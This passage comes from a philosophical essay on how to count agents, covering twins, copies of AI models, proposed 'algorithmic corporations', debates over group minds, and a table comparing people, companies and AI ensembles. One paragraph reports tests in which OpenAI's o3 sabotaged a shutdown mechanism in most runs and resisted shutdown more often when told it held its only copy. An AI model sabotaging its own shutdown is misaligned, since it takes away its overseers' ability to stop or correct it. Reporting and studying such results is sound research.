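They explain the idea with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free. The law then has to treat them as one agent.

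Two agents can have the same goal without sharing it. If two friends each want to climb Kilimanjaro, one friend's success doesn't satisfy the other. Two copies of a model that each aim to win a contract for themselves are rivals, even if their instructions are identical. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models do care about their copies. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after shutdown, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This is weak evidence of concern for copies, because the added words also made the shutdown sound more final.

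Counting agents by their goals alone can give too low a number. Twins who share every goal may still know different things, and one may make a mistake that the other could have prevented. A court deciding whom to fine might reasonably count the twins as one agent, but a buyer trying to discover a secret price limit would care which twin knew it. Arbel and colleagues include beliefs in their bundles, but their twins example depends only on desires. They also admit that the bundles are hard to find, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

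Arbel and colleagues propose that the law should encourage coherent agents to form. An "algorithmic corporation" would belong to human owners, but AI systems would run it. It could hold money and computing power, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. AI managers who gave control to systems with other goals would risk losing those resources, and badly run corporations would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to have fairly consistent goals. Human companies face similar pressures and still suffer from infighting, so the survivors' goals may be less consistent than they expect. But if the plan worked, the number of agents would depend partly on how lawmakers had written the rules.

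### What the members already explain

Rupert gives the most detailed reply to List's argument that social scientists need group agents to explain firms and states. An appeal court might unanimously uphold a conviction even though none of its judges believes that the defendant is guilty. Each judge has a reason for the vote, such as respect for precedent or fear of a riot. Those reasons explain the ruling, and saying that the court itself believes the defendant is guilty would add nothing to the explanation.

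List and Pettit answer that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes in such complicated ways that we could hardly persuade or pressure the group by thinking only about individuals. Rupert finds this puzzling, because their own work describes the procedures that turn individual votes into group decisions. Anyone who knows the procedure knows whom to approach, and Rupert points out that the American lobbying industry depends on such knowledge.

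Another defence compares groups with brains. Neurons explain what people do, yet we still attribute beliefs to people, so perhaps we should still attribute beliefs to courts even though judges' beliefs explain what courts do. Rupert replies that neurons and beliefs are different kinds of thing, so a neural explanation doesn't make beliefs redundant. But a court's beliefs are supposed to be the same kind of thing as a judge's, and we shouldn't assume there are more beliefs than we need.

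Rupert also describes what would be better evidence for group minds. Physicists begin with a simple equation for a pendulum and add terms for friction and an outside push. The resulting family of equations fits many different systems, which is strong evidence that those systems belong to one kind. If researchers could adjust good models of human thinking in the same way to fit companies, they would have evidence that companies think. A company that maximises profit may already fit the same equations as a person managing a household budget, but Rupert thinks a match over such a small range proves little. He sketches how his own measure of integration might be altered for groups, but worries that almost any lasting system would meet the altered standard.

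Rupert concludes that the prospects for finding real cognitive states in groups are dim, though he thinks much depends on research nobody has done. His argument is convincing for a single vote, but weaker for a company that keeps a cautious lending policy for forty years while its entire staff changes. Employees' reasons can explain each loan, but those reasons will often include the company's policy. An explanation in terms of individuals then has to mention something very like a goal of the company.

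The demand for economy could also count against some individuals. In Dulberg's simulated creature, the four networks' estimates explain every move, so by Rupert's reasoning we wouldn't need to say that the creature itself wants to keep all four of its levels steady. The same would apply to a person only if the person's parts really had beliefs and goals, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that a company's employees do.

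### Six cases compared

The table applies the five proposed differences to six kinds of system. The answers for ensembles and multi-agent systems assume that each model working on its own context is an agent. The row for the mixture-of-experts model covers a single conversation.

| | Do its parts act as agents themselves? | How closely do the parts connect? | Would a ban on nested minds exclude it? | Does it have one point of view? | Do its members explain its behaviour better? |
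|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No | Very closely | No | Mostly | No |
| Split-brain patient | Perhaps, in some tests | Closely within each hemisphere, weakly between them | Only if each hemisphere has a mind | In daily life, but perhaps not in some tests | Perhaps, in some tests |
| Company | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Sometimes | Disputed |
| Mixture-of-experts model | No | Very closely | No | Roughly | No |
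| Ensemble | Yes | Only through the rule that combines their answers | Yes, if the models have minds | No | Yes |
| Multi-agent system | Yes | Weakly through text, more closely through shared caches | Yes, if the agents have minds | Only if the agents work from a shared plan | Usually |
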